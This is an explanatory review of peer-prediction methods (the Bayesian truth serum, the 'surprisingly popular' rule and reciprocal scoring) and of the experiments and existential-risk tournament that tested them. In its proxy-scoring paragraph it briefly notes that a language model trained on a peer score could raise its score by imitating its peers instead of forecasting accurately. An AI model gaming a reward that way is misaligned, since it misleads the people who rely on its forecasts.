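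The theorem does not rule out other equilibria. If everyone swaps the two words in both their answers and their predictions, every score stays the same. Kong and Schoenebeck summarise Prelec's result as showing that an honest group's total score is at least as high as in any other equilibrium. Lehmann cites critics who found dishonest equilibria that score at least as high as honesty. Both can be right, because swapping the words gives the same total as honesty, and unanimity does too when α is 1.

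### Groups of three

The theorem holds only for a large enough group, and the size required depends on the prior, which the organiser doesn't know. In a small group the serum can reward lying. The finite version of the formula adds one imaginary answer of each kind to keep the shares away from zero. With three forecasters, each comparison uses one other person's answer plus the two imaginary ones, so the share saying "worrying" is either one third or two thirds. The matching prediction is 31.5% or 41.4%. The share is therefore higher than predicted in both cases, and even a reassured forecaster scores better by saying "worrying": she expects +0.19 per comparison if she lies and −0.20 if she tells the truth.

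Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, give a similar example and then a version of the serum that works for any group of three or more. It asks the same two questions but scores the answers differently.

1. The organiser picks two other forecasters, a reference and a peer.
2. The organiser takes the reference's prediction for "worrying" and measures its distance to 0 or to 1, whichever is nearer.
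3. If the forecaster said "worrying", the organiser raises the prediction by that distance. If she said "reassuring", the organiser lowers it by the same distance.
4. The organiser scores the adjusted prediction against the peer's answer, using one minus the Brier penalty, and adds the same score for the forecaster's own prediction.

Suppose the forecaster is worried and the reference is reassured. The reference predicted 0.315, so the adjusted prediction is 0.631 if she says "worrying" and 0 if she says "reassuring". The Brier score favours whichever prediction is closer to what she would believe if she knew both results.

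| Her research | Reference's prediction | Her belief if she knew both results | Adjusted if she says "worrying" | Adjusted if she says "reassuring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worrying | 0.414 | 0.521 | 0.829 | 0 |
| Worrying | 0.315 | 0.339 | 0.631 | 0 |
| Reassuring | 0.414 | 0.339 | 0.829 | 0 |
| Reassuring | 0.315 | 0.304 | 0.631 | 0 |

In every row the honest answer gives the closer number, though only just in the last one. This always works because the reference's prediction lies between what the forecaster would believe after worrying research and what she would believe after reassuring research. Moving that prediction up or down by the same amount therefore puts the honest option nearer to her belief. On average, honesty earns a worried forecaster 0.09 more than lying and a reassured one 0.05 more. The scores always lie between 0 and 2, so no forecaster owes the organiser money.

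Witkowski and Parkes's version still needs a common prior and handles only yes-or-no answers, though Lehmann reports that Radanovic and Faltings (2013) extended the idea to more categories. It also loses the original's protection against forecasters agreeing on an answer. If everyone says "reassuring" and predicts 0% for "worrying", each of them gets the maximum of 2, while honest forecasters in the example average 1.46. For groups of four or more, Witkowski and Parkes suggest that the organiser fix the total budget, leave out one forecaster at random and give her whatever the others did not earn. The group's total is then the same whether its members agree on an answer or answer honestly.

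### Telling people that honesty pays

Most tests on people have used surveys where respondents may not answer truthfully. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices* (2012), Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec asked academic psychologists about their own misconduct, and 2,155 replied. The researchers promised all of them a donation to charity, but told one group that the donation would grow with the truthfulness of their answers. They gave that group a link to Prelec's paper instead of an explanation. In that group, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others, and 35% admitted to presenting an unexpected finding as one they had predicted, compared with 27%. Nobody knew the true rates, so the study supports the serum only if we assume that more confessions mean more honesty.

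Ray Weaver and Prelec (2013) ran experiments in which they could detect some false answers. They asked people which names and terms they recognised from a list that included invented ones. According to Lehmann's account, respondents who were told that honest answers would earn more claimed to recognise fewer invented items, even when the researchers also paid them a little for every item they claimed to know. In another experiment, people deciding how much of their real earnings to donate gave 44%. A group asked hypothetically said they would give 77%, while another group asked hypothetically, but under the serum, said 47%.

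Morgan Frank and colleagues (2017) had online workers flip coins and roll dice and report the results, with extra pay for heads and high numbers. They told some workers that an algorithm from MIT would rate how truthful and informative their answers were, and that the top third would get a 50-cent bonus. These workers exaggerated less. Showing them their scores as they went along made little further difference.

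The workers must have been reacting to what Frank and colleagues told them, because the formula itself cannot explain this result. Everyone knows that a fair coin lands heads half the time, so one person's flip gives her no information about anyone else's. If everyone is honest and predicts 50%, a true report and a false one both score ln(0.5 / 0.5), which is zero. If 60% claimed heads while the group still predicted 50%, claiming heads would score +0.18 and claiming tails −0.22, so a worker who flipped tails would score higher by lying.

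Lehmann criticises nearly all the tests for telling people that honesty maximises their reward without explaining the mechanism. He calls this the "intimidation method" and points out that it would work equally well if the researchers never calculated a score. The announcement may also be false, since honesty maximises a person's expected reward only if the others are honest and the theorem's assumptions hold. In at least one study, by Zhou and colleagues (2019), honest respondents did not maximise their expected reward. A 2011 experiment by Shaw and colleagues on rating content also suggests that the announcement matters more than the formula. Raters who were given the announcement were more accurate than raters rewarded under a proper scoring rule, which in theory gives the better incentive.

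One of Weaver and Prelec's experiments did test the formula. They didn't promise participants that honesty would raise their scores, but let them watch their scores change after each question. The participants, of whom there were only 27, claimed to recognize fewer invented items as the survey went on. This is the closest human parallel to training a language model on the score, since the participants had only their scores to learn from.

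Even the announcement has had mixed results. Barrage and Lee (2010) asked students to vote on donating to a public good. 40% voted for it when the donation was real, 81% when it was hypothetical, and 66% when it was hypothetical under the serum. Warning students about this bias beforehand worked just as well. Baillon and colleagues (2022) found that the serum made no difference to answers about health, well-being and language knowledge, although it slightly reduced how often people left a pre-selected answer in place.

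Two later studies were registered reports, meaning that reviewers approved the design before the researchers collected any data. In *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, Schoenegger and Verheyen tried to replicate Schoenegger's earlier finding that the serum changed people's answers to questions from philosophy and psychology. Respondents rated seven statements, on topics such as torture and determinism, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". One group received a flat fee and another answered under the serum. A third received extra money equal to the serum's expected bonus, and a fourth made the predictions without any bonus, so that the researchers could separate the serum's effect from the effects of the extra money and of making predictions. They aimed for 175 people in each group, enough to detect a small effect.

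The serum group's answers did not differ significantly from the flat-fee group's. But people have little reason to lie about determinism, so the serum may have had nothing to correct. There was also weak evidence that the act of making predictions itself changed people's answers, which would complicate any study that compares the serum with an ordinary survey.

In *Does Truth Pay?*, Neville and Williams (2025) asked sensitive questions instead. They assigned 877 people to the serum, the serum with part of the bonus paid halfway through, or ordinary pay, and all three groups made predictions. They expected the serum groups to agree more often with socially undesirable statements, but those groups agreed less often than the group on ordinary pay. The early payment, which was meant to build trust, did not help. As in the study of psychologists, nobody knew the respondents' true attitudes, but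 this fall in admissions is evidence against the serum if a rise would be evidence for it.

These surveys were mainly about things people already knew, such as their own conduct and opinions. A forecaster's main temptation is to skip the research. The serum's reward for research in the example therefore matters more for forecasting, and none of these surveys measured it.

### The surprisingly popular answer

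In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy used the same two questions to combine people's answers. Their rule needs no payments, whereas the information score is a payment intended to make people honest. Luo and Liu (2019), in *Machine Truth Serum*, write the rule as a comparison between an answer's actual share and its average predicted share. With two possible answers, the organiser picks the one whose actual share is higher than predicted.

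Prelec and colleagues illustrate the rule by asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large, famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know about Harrisburg usually realise that most people don't. Suppose 65% say yes and predict that 80% will, while 35% say no and predict that 70% will say yes. The average prediction for "no" is then 0.65 × 20% + 0.35 × 30%, or 23.5%. The actual share is higher, at 35%, so the rule correctly picks "no" even though the majority said yes.

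Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 questions for which they had also measured people's confidence, the rule made 35.8% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence. Luo and Liu adapted the rule to combine machine classifiers, which don't predict one another's answers, by training extra models to predict how many of the other classifiers would agree. They report better results than majority voting on a range of datasets.

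In the rare-event example, the rule would always give a very large group the right answer, even though no member ever puts the probability of the event above 23%. If the event is coming, 80% of a large group say "worrying", while members predict 39% on average, so the rule picks "worrying". If it isn't coming, 30% say "worrying" and the average prediction is 34%, so the rule picks "reassuring".

With a group of 100, the gap between 30% and 34% is small enough that, when the event is not coming, chance alone would push the worried share above the prediction about one time in nine. Since the event happens only 10% of the time, about half of the rule's warnings would be false.

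Shared sources would make this worse, and adding more people would not help. If everyone had read the same mistaken article, 80% might be worried whether or not the event was coming. Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, assume that most people's signals are nearly independent once the truth is fixed, but say this would be a poor assumption for political questions on which everyone follows the same few news sources.

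Tests on future events have produced smaller gains than the trivia questions did. Lee and colleagues (2018) applied the rule to American football games. According to Lehmann, predictions from respondents who called themselves extremely knowledgeable were slightly worse than those of media experts. Lee and colleagues had originally reported that they were slightly better, but later corrected this. Rutchick and colleagues (2020) tested the rule on football, basketball and the 2018 US midterm elections. Among respondents with demonstrated expertise, it did slightly better than other ways of combining predictions.

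The rule did no better than a coin toss in an experiment by Chen and colleagues. They asked 199 people at the National University of Singapore to judge which of four price ranges digital artworks fell into, and to predict the group's average judgment. The prices were current, so the experiment tested estimation, not forecasting. The rule's guarantee covers only questions with two possible answers, so they merged the four ranges into "low" and "high". The rule was right for 10 of the 20 artworks, and always saying "low" would have been right for 11. For 16 of the 20, the gap between actual and predicted shares was too small to distinguish from chance.

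Chen and colleagues' own method uses the same data more fully. It estimates what the group's average would be if each price range were the true one, based on how people's predictions of that average vary with their own beliefs. It then picks the range whose estimated average is closest to the actual average. On the low-or-high question it was right 12 times, which was not statistically significantly different from the rule's result. It found the exact range for 5 artworks, compared with 3 for choosing the range that people gave the highest average probability.

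Somebody in a group may already know the answer to a trivia question, and people who know it can often tell why others get it wrong. Nobody knows the result of a football game in advance. The 2017 rule can draw out what the group's members collectively know, but if the result still depends on chance, all of that knowledge supports only a probability. An organiser asking about extinction wants that probability, but the rule returns a yes or a no, and the serum, as Lehmann notes, only accepts answers chosen from a fixed list. Reciprocal scoring lets forecasters state probabilities directly and rewards them for predicting the probabilities that others will state.

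## Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues designed reciprocal scoring to reward intersubjective accuracy, or skill at predicting other people's forecasts. The organiser takes forecasters who have already done well on questions with known outcomes, divides them into separate teams and asks everyone for a number, such as a probability or a death toll. The organiser scores each forecaster against the other team, which is her reference panel. Her prize shrinks as the squared distance between her number and the panel's median grows. Using the median stops a few extreme answers from moving the target.

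Reciprocal scoring is much simpler than the truth serum. The organiser needs no prior and no batch of similar questions, and the forecaster gives only one answer. She can learn her score as soon as both teams have finished, even if the question is about the year 2100.

Karger and colleagues mainly wanted a method for policy questions, which no outcome can settle. Suppose a government wants to know whether a mask mandate would save lives. Forecasts of how many people will die if the government imposes one, and how many if it doesn't, may not show the mandate's effect, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when a pandemic is severe. A forecaster who is certain that masks save lives may still predict more deaths with a mandate. Karger and colleagues instead ask how many people would die if the mandate started immediately and nothing else changed, and compare the answer with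 a forecast for the world as it is. Only one of those two worlds can happen, so nobody can check the difference.

### Anna, Bob and Charlie

Karger and colleagues explain the incentives with an example in which three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero, 100 million or 500 million. Answering zero takes no effort, 100 million takes a quick search, and 500 million takes serious modelling. All three win a prize if their answers match, and otherwise they win nothing.

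If everyone says 500 million, nobody gains by changing only her own answer, so this is an equilibrium. Everyone saying 100 million or everyone saying zero is also an equilibrium, and those answers take less work. The organiser can't penalise the lazy answers because she doesn't know that 500 million is the careful one.

Karger and colleagues rule out the two lazy equilibria by assuming that Anna always does the modelling, whatever the others do. Bob and Charlie know that the group includes someone like her, though they needn't know who it is. They also expect anyone who does the modelling to reach the same answer. Bob can then win only by giving the careful answer, and he has to do the modelling to find it. If the prize is worth the work, everyone says 500 million. Karger and colleagues say this argument holds even with a million forecasters.

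It holds at that size only because one dissenting answer cancels everyone's prize. The rule that Karger and colleagues recommend for real tournaments rewards closeness to a median, which one diligent person barely affects. If Anna has eleven teammates who all say 100 million, her team's median is 100 million, and the other team does best to say 100 million too. The median would reach 500 million only if more than half of the team did the modelling.

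The method therefore depends heavily on who is on the teams. The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out in *Mantic Monday 11/15* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2021) that good forecasters will give a weak answer if they expect weak forecasters to give it. Superforecasters avoid this problem only if they know that the others are good, know that the others know it, and so on.

### Four worries and their remedies

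Karger and colleagues discuss four ways in which forecasters might depart from honest, careful answers. One is that a forecaster might think the other team is too optimistic about pandemics and lower her own number to match. Their remedy is to recruit only people with strong records, so that she has little reason to expect the other team to be biased.

She might also ignore something that only she knows. Their example is an article in an uncommon language, which the other team probably hasn't read. The remedy here is large teams whose members share what they find. If each person on a 50-person team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that the whole team misses it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But if each person has only a 1% chance, the team misses it 61% of the time. A team of twelve, the size that Karger and colleagues used in their tournament, would miss it 28%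 of the time even if each person had a 10% chance.

Their other two worries are laziness and cheating. To discourage laziness, they suggest choosing people who value their reputations, requiring everyone to contribute visibly to team discussions, and holding a competition where outside judges rate the written reasoning. Two friends on opposite teams could cheat by agreeing on a number in advance. The organiser can make this harder by keeping team membership anonymous, monitoring how people reason, and using more than two teams.

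Several of these remedies rely on evidence of accuracy from outside the peer score. Forecasters build a strong record on earlier questions that had outcomes, and a judge who rates the reasoning adds a separate check. Recruiting skilled people may also have a drawback, since Lehmann suggests they could be better at colluding.

### A model without shared evidence

Karger and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for honesty. In their model, a forecaster chooses how much effort to put into research, and more effort gives her a more precise finding. She then submits a forecast f. Her payoff is

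−a(f − θ)² − b(f − m)² − the cost of her effort,

where θ is the true answer and m is the average of everyone's forecasts. The number a measures how much she cares about the truth for its own sake, and b is the size of the prize for matching the others. Her best forecast is a weighted average,

f = (1 − r) × her estimate of θ + r × her estimate of m, where r = b / (a + b).

In the model she knows only what her own research found, so that is her best estimate of θ. Everyone else's findings scatter around θ, so if the others report honestly, her finding is also her best estimate of m, and she reports it exactly, however large r is. A bigger prize also makes research more worthwhile, because a more precise finding brings her report closer to both the truth and the others' reports.

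The result requires *a* > 0. If forecasters care only about the prize, any number they all settle on, including zero, is again an equilibrium. A language model whose only training reward is a peer score has nothing corresponding to *a*.

In the model, forecasters also have no evidence in common, although real forecasters read many of the same studies and news reports. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, analysed a game with the same trade-off between truth and matching, but gave everyone a public signal as well as a private one. Each player knows that all the others see the public signal too.

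For example, suppose a well-known study estimates that pandemics will kill 100 million people. A forecaster's own research, which is just as precise, suggests 200 million, so her best estimate is the midpoint, 150 million. She expects the others' private findings to average 150 million as well, but they have all read the study, so she expects their best estimates to average 125 million. By the same reasoning, she expects the others to predict an average of 112.5 million for one another's estimates. Each further step halves the remaining distance to 100 million, the only estimate that everyone has seen.

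In Morris and Shin's equilibrium, a forecaster whose two signals are equally precise gives her own research a weight of (1 − r) / (2 − r). The last column below, derived from their model, gives the expected squared error of the average of twelve forecasts, as a fraction of the error an organiser would get by copying the study.

| Weight on matching peers (r) | Weight on her own research | Her forecast | Error of twelve forecasters' average |
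|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1/2 | 150 million | 0.27 |
| 50% | 1/3 | 133 million | 0.45 |
| 80% | 1/6 | 117 million | 0.70 |
| Approaching 100% | Approaching 0 | Approaching 100 million | Approaching 1 |

Averaging cancels most of the errors in people's private research, but it can't cancel an error in the study, because everyone shares it. An organiser with twelve forecasters would want each forecaster to put 12/13 of the weight on their own research, which would reduce the error to 0.08. Paying for agreement encourages them to put more weight on the study instead. If they care only about the prize, the organiser learns nothing from their forecasts that wasn't already in the study.

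People may not think that many steps ahead. A forecaster who cares only about matching, but assumes that the others will give their best estimates, reports 125 million and so still puts a weight of 1/4 on her research. How much private information forecasters reveal depends partly on how sophisticated they are, and in this case more sophisticated forecasters reveal less.

Shared evidence also weakens the incentive to do research. Morris and Shin note that when people put less weight on private information, they have less reason to gather it. Karger and colleagues adapted their model from Myatt and Wallace's *Endogenous Information Acquisition in Coordination Games* (2012), in which people choose which of several sources to study. People in that 2012 model attend to the clearest sources, even if they are inaccurate. A forecaster in a reciprocal tournament could likewise score better by reading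 one famous estimate than by working through a more accurate but obscure one.

### What both teams know

Waggoner and Chen's result about common knowledge explains why forecasts follow the public signal rather than private research. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A study that both teams are known to have read meets that standard, while a forecaster's own research does not.

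In the rare-event example, the only common knowledge is the event's prior probability, 0.1. Suppose first that the organiser pays each forecaster for being close to the average forecast of another large team, whose members haven't compared notes. A worried forecaster expects 41.4% of the other team to be worried and say 0.229, and the rest to say 0.031. She therefore expects an average of 0.113 and should report that. But forecasters on the other team can reason in the same way, which would change their average and so the number she should report.

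| | Worried, paid on average | Reassured, paid on average | Worried, paid on median | Reassured, paid on median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own belief | 0.229 | 0.031 | 0.229 | 0.031 |
| Best report if the other team is honest | 0.113 | 0.093 | 0.076 | 0.037 |
| Best report if the other team reasons one step | 0.101 | 0.099 | 0.046 | 0.038 |
| Where the reasoning ends | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

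When payment depends on the average, the reasoning ends at 0.1, and the research doesn't affect the forecasts. Waggoner and Chen proved the general result that if players start from honest estimates of an average and repeatedly work out their best replies, they end up at the answer their common knowledge implies.

The median does worse in this example. The other team's median will be 0.229 if the event is coming, because most of its members will be worried, and 0.031 if it isn't. Even a worried forecaster thinks the low median is much more likely, so she should report 0.076. With this reasoning, everybody ends up reporting 0.038, less than half the probability they all started from.

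Waggoner and Chen found a related problem when players have to name the median or the most likely value of some quantity. In one example with only two possible answers, both players sometimes know for certain which is right. They can still give the wrong answer, because each is unsure what the other knows.

Karger and colleagues want team members to share their research, which can restore the incentive to be honest. If everyone on a large team announces her result, the team will see whether about 80% or about 30% of its members are worried, and will be nearly certain whether the event is coming. The other team will reach the same conclusion from its own research. The two medians will then be both close to 1 or both close to 0, so each forecaster does best to say what she believes.

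Sharing works by making scattered private findings known to both teams. It doesn't help with knowledge that the other team is unlikely to acquire, such as an expert's unpublished results. Lehmann similarly warns that experts may hold back private information if they doubt the reference panel's median will reflect it.

### A test with known outcomes

Karger and colleagues first tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers would soon be known. In early June 2021 they recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and asked them to predict ten quantities for 30 June, including new COVID-19 cases in India, the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes worldwide. For each quantity, participants gave five numbers that they thought it had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below. The researchers excluded some participants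 under rules they had registered in advance, which left 1,284.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups, each with five prizes of $100. In the Brier group, the prizes went to the people whose forecasts came closest to the outcomes. In the reciprocal group, they went to the people whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, they went to people drawn by lottery.

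The main measure was the squared distance between a person's middle estimate and the actual outcome. The secondary measure was the sum of the squared distances for all five numbers. The researchers rescaled both so that the control group's mean was zero and lower scores were better.

| Group | People | Median error, middle estimate | Median error, all five numbers | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
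| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Reciprocal | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Brier | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

On the main measure, the reciprocal group was significantly more accurate than the control group (p = 0.001) and did not differ significantly from the Brier group (p = 0.40). Ordinary participants also worked about as hard for a prize for matching experts as for a prize for being right, spending similar amounts of time and consulting similar numbers of sources.

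The study does not establish that the two scores are equally good. The group means, which give more influence to very bad forecasts, improved on the control group by 0.18 under the Brier prize and 0.12 under the reciprocal prize. The 0.06 difference has a margin of error of roughly 0.13, so reciprocal scoring could have lost a good part of the Brier prize's benefit without the study detecting it.

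The secondary measure did favour the Brier group (p = 0.03), but it rewards people for putting all five numbers close to their best guess, whether or not they are that certain. The Brier group's instructions showed that a narrower range could earn a better score, though they also warned against overconfidence. The reciprocal group learned that it should match the width of the superforecasters' ranges. For new cases in India, the Brier group's median answers ran from about 74,000 to 158,000 and the reciprocal group's from about 65,000 to 197,000. The Brier group's advantage on this measure may therefore reflect what the groups learned about ranges more than any difference in their knowledge of the world.

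The choice of reference panel matters more for unanswerable questions. The 17 superforecasters on the panel had a reason to be accurate because they were competing for prizes based on actual outcomes, under the same terms as the Brier group. The reciprocal participants could not change the panel's answers, so they could not coordinate with it on a low-effort response.

The researchers also told the reciprocal group that superforecasters are very accurate and that the best strategy was to be as accurate as possible. A participant who believed this would have treated the panel's forecasts as a stand-in for the truth. Lehmann therefore considers the experiment closer to "proxy scoring", in which an organiser scores people against an estimate that should be better than their own. The experiment did not test a closed loop, in which each group's pay depends only on the other group's forecasts and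 nobody earns anything for being right. (The instructions did say that the superforecasters' own scores would depend on matching one another, but this contradicts the paper's description of the panel's prizes.)

### Thirteen pandemic policies

Karger and colleagues' second study did use a closed loop. In the summer of 2020, they recruited two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records. Each person's bonus depended on how close their forecasts came to the other team's median. The teams predicted US deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, first as things stood and then under eleven policies and two bundles of policies. Over two weeks, they worked alone for four days and then discussed the questions with their teammates.

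The forecasters expected a combination of a federal mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, with a median estimate of 48,000 in 2020. They expected the stay-at-home order alone to save 27,500 lives, and a $20 billion prize for a vaccine to save none that year. The two teams ranked the 13 options in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

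A high correlation shows that the teams could predict each other, which is what their bonuses rewarded. It is weaker evidence that they were right, because teams using the same sources would also give similar answers. Alexander had looked into the question himself and judged one prominent study of COVID-19 policies the best available. He wrote that he wouldn't be too impressed even if the forecasters had matched its findings, since they could have found the study and repeated its results.

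Later research supports some of the rankings. Karger and colleagues cite a study of 114 European areas that found limits on large gatherings were among the least effective measures. The forecasters had ranked a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people second from last. But several analyses found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had rated the best single policy. Karger and colleagues reply that their hypothetical order was stricter than most real ones.

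The two forecasts for the world as it stood could be compared with actual deaths. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the true figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median forecast was about 110,000, and the median forecaster gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000 deaths. The country had recorded almost 317,000 by the end of September.

These errors don't show that the ranking of policies was wrong, since an organiser can misjudge the size of a pandemic and still know which measures work best. The 2020 forecast was also similar to other projections from around that time. But the agreement between the teams didn't reveal that their numbers were so far off.

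The researchers then asked participants, anonymously, whether they had reported their true beliefs. Of the 19 who completed the survey, 12 said they always had. The other 7 said they had sometimes reported something else, and estimated the average difference at about 15%.

Their reasons match the worries Karger and colleagues had raised. All seven said they had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if it was objectively inaccurate. Five thought they saw patterns in how people would respond, four suspected the other team of bias, and three believed they had information the other team lacked. These numbers are small and self-reported, but more than a third of a carefully chosen panel admitted to adjusting their answers in a tournament that lasted only two weeks.

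### Later tests

No published experiment appears to have repeated the first study with two ordinary groups that predict only each other. Lehmann's review covers work up to May 2025. He assesses reciprocal scoring based on the two original studies and says it would be most interesting to see whether the method works outside their setup.

Researchers have studied proxy scoring more. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) applied it to data from a large geopolitical forecasting tournament and found it competitive with ordinary proper scores when there were few questions. This is plausible because the results of a few questions depend a good deal on luck, while a combined forecast from many people is steadier. Lehmann also reports a 2025 experiment by Atanasov and colleagues on unlikely events, in which proxy scores made people's forecasts significantly more accurate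 than unrewarded ones and about as accurate as forecasts rewarded with the Brier score.

A 2018 study by Court and colleagues came closer to scoring forecasters only against each other. Participants predicted the box-office revenue of Australian films and earned more if they were near the group's median. They did better than random guessing, but they were much more accurate on other questions, where the researchers scored their estimates against real revenues. The two sets of questions may have differed in difficulty, and Lehmann says it is unclear how well participants understood the reward, so the result is only weak evidence that forecasts are less accurate when they aren't scored against outcomes.

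*Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes* also applies proxy scoring to language models. It scores each model against the combined forecast of other models, after pushing that forecast further towards 0 or 1. These scores correlated strongly with scores based on outcomes, which is evidence that a peer score can measure forecasting skill in models that already have some. Training a model to maximise the score is a harder test, because the model could raise its score by becoming more like its peers.

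The designers of reciprocal scoring have been cautious about relying on it alone. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) call scores based on other people's forecasts a "silver standard", and would trust them only when they demonstrably reduce noise or bias in forecasts or help to predict outcomes that someone can check. They also propose "shadowing", in which forecasters answer each long-range question with both their own forecast and a prediction of the other team's median. The organiser can score the prediction within days and the forecast once the outcome is known. Later that year, the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring for questions about human extinction.

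## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 and put 172 questions to 169 people. Some were superforecasters and the others were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Rose Hadshar, in an analysis written with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But its tables include answers from 88 superforecasters, so the two figures may be swapped.

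Participants went through four stages. They first made forecasts alone, then joined teams, where they exchanged arguments, wrote up their reasoning and revised their forecasts. The organisers advertised pay of $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, for at least three hours a week over three or four months. Participants who both wrote persuasive rationales and accurately predicted others' forecasts could also earn bonuses.

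The tournament used reciprocal scoring for forecasts about years after 2030. Participants estimated the probability of extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, so reciprocal scoring applied to the last two dates. For each of these dates, they gave their own forecast and predicted separately what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Their scores depended on the two predictions, so the tournament's two groups served as the reference panels.

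In the 2020 pandemic study, forecasters gave a single number as both their forecast and their guess about the other team, and some admitted to adjusting it. In this tournament, a participant who believed 5% and expected the superforecasters to say 1% could report both numbers. Neither she nor the panel's members had any reason to move their own forecasts towards the panel's, so they avoided the chain of guesses about guesses that can pull everyone back to common knowledge. The drawback is that she earned nothing for the accuracy of her own probability of extinction, the number the organisers most wanted. Researching extinction could increase her reward only if it helped her persuade others or guess what they would conclude.

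The expert panel was also unusual. Readers commenting on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted from the full report that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. They also noted that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that pays a lot of attention to extinction risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A participant predicting "the experts" had to predict this group, whose views may differ from those of experts in general.

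### What the two groups expected

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. The AI question counted a fall in population to below 5,000 as extinction. The figures below are medians for 2100, and those for AI come only from the AI experts.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
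| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Months of discussion changed few minds, even though participants could earn money by persuading each other. One participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies to his comments, and by then he had forgotten the details.

The absolute probabilities are shaky. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. In the institute's survey of the public, people gave estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in …") than in percentages. The effect is probably smaller for people who are used to working with probabilities, but nobody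 has measured it. A peer score wouldn't reveal this effect, because the wording of a question can shift people's forecasts and their predictions of one another's forecasts together.

### Good predictors of others gave lower risks

Participants with higher intersubjective accuracy gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe and extinction from every source. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (Clancy, 2023) reports that the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted others' forecasts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the fifth who did worst put it at 7%. Among the experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

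Hadshar gives similar comparisons for AI. The best-predicting fifth of superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters overall. The median was 0.24% for the best-predicting fifth of experts and 3% for experts overall, but that fifth contained only five people, so its median is one person's answer.

Clancy thinks the good predictors were probably better judges. Predicting what the other side will say plausibly requires understanding its arguments, and the people who understood them best still thought extinction unlikely. There is also some evidence that people who do well at reciprocal scoring make more accurate short-range forecasts, as in the experiment with ten quantities in June 2021. But a participant can learn roughly what number a group will give without understanding why, particularly after months of reading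 its members' comments.

The other reading is that superforecasters were better at predicting the consensus. They outscored experts overall, and Hadshar reports that their whole advantage came from predicting other superforecasters. The two groups predicted experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small social group who have discussed forecasts with one another at length, so they may simply have known what their friends would say.

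That explains only half of the result. If familiarity were all that mattered, the experts would have predicted experts better than the superforecasters did, but they didn't. Perhaps the superforecasters understood the experts better than the experts understood one another, or perhaps the experts came from such different fields that they hardly knew one another's views. Comparing the two groups can't show which explanation is right, or why good predictors gave lower risk estimates *within* each group.

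A forecaster who assumes that others think as she does can also predict the consensus accurately without any skill, if her own view happens to be common. The organisers later reported that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how much long-range risk others would see in it, which is the error this assumption would produce. Suppose a participant uses her own extinction forecast as her prediction for both groups, and her score is the sum of her squared errors in percentage points.

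| Her own forecast | Error on the superforecasters' 1% | Error on the experts' 6% | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (best-predicting superforecasters) | 0.6 | 5.6 | 32 |
| 7% (worst-predicting superforecasters) | 6 | 1 | 37 |
| 1.1% (best-predicting experts) | 0.1 | 4.9 | 24 |
| 32% (worst-predicting experts) | 31 | 26 | 1,637 |

A forecast can be far above a median of 1%, but at most one percentage point below it. Projecting one's own forecast onto others could therefore explain much of the gap among experts, since anyone who did so with a forecast of 32% would score terribly. It explains little of the gap among superforecasters, because 0.4% and 7% score about equally well here. Better judgment and closer acquaintance with other superforecasters are still the likelier explanations for that gap.

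### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute reported the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

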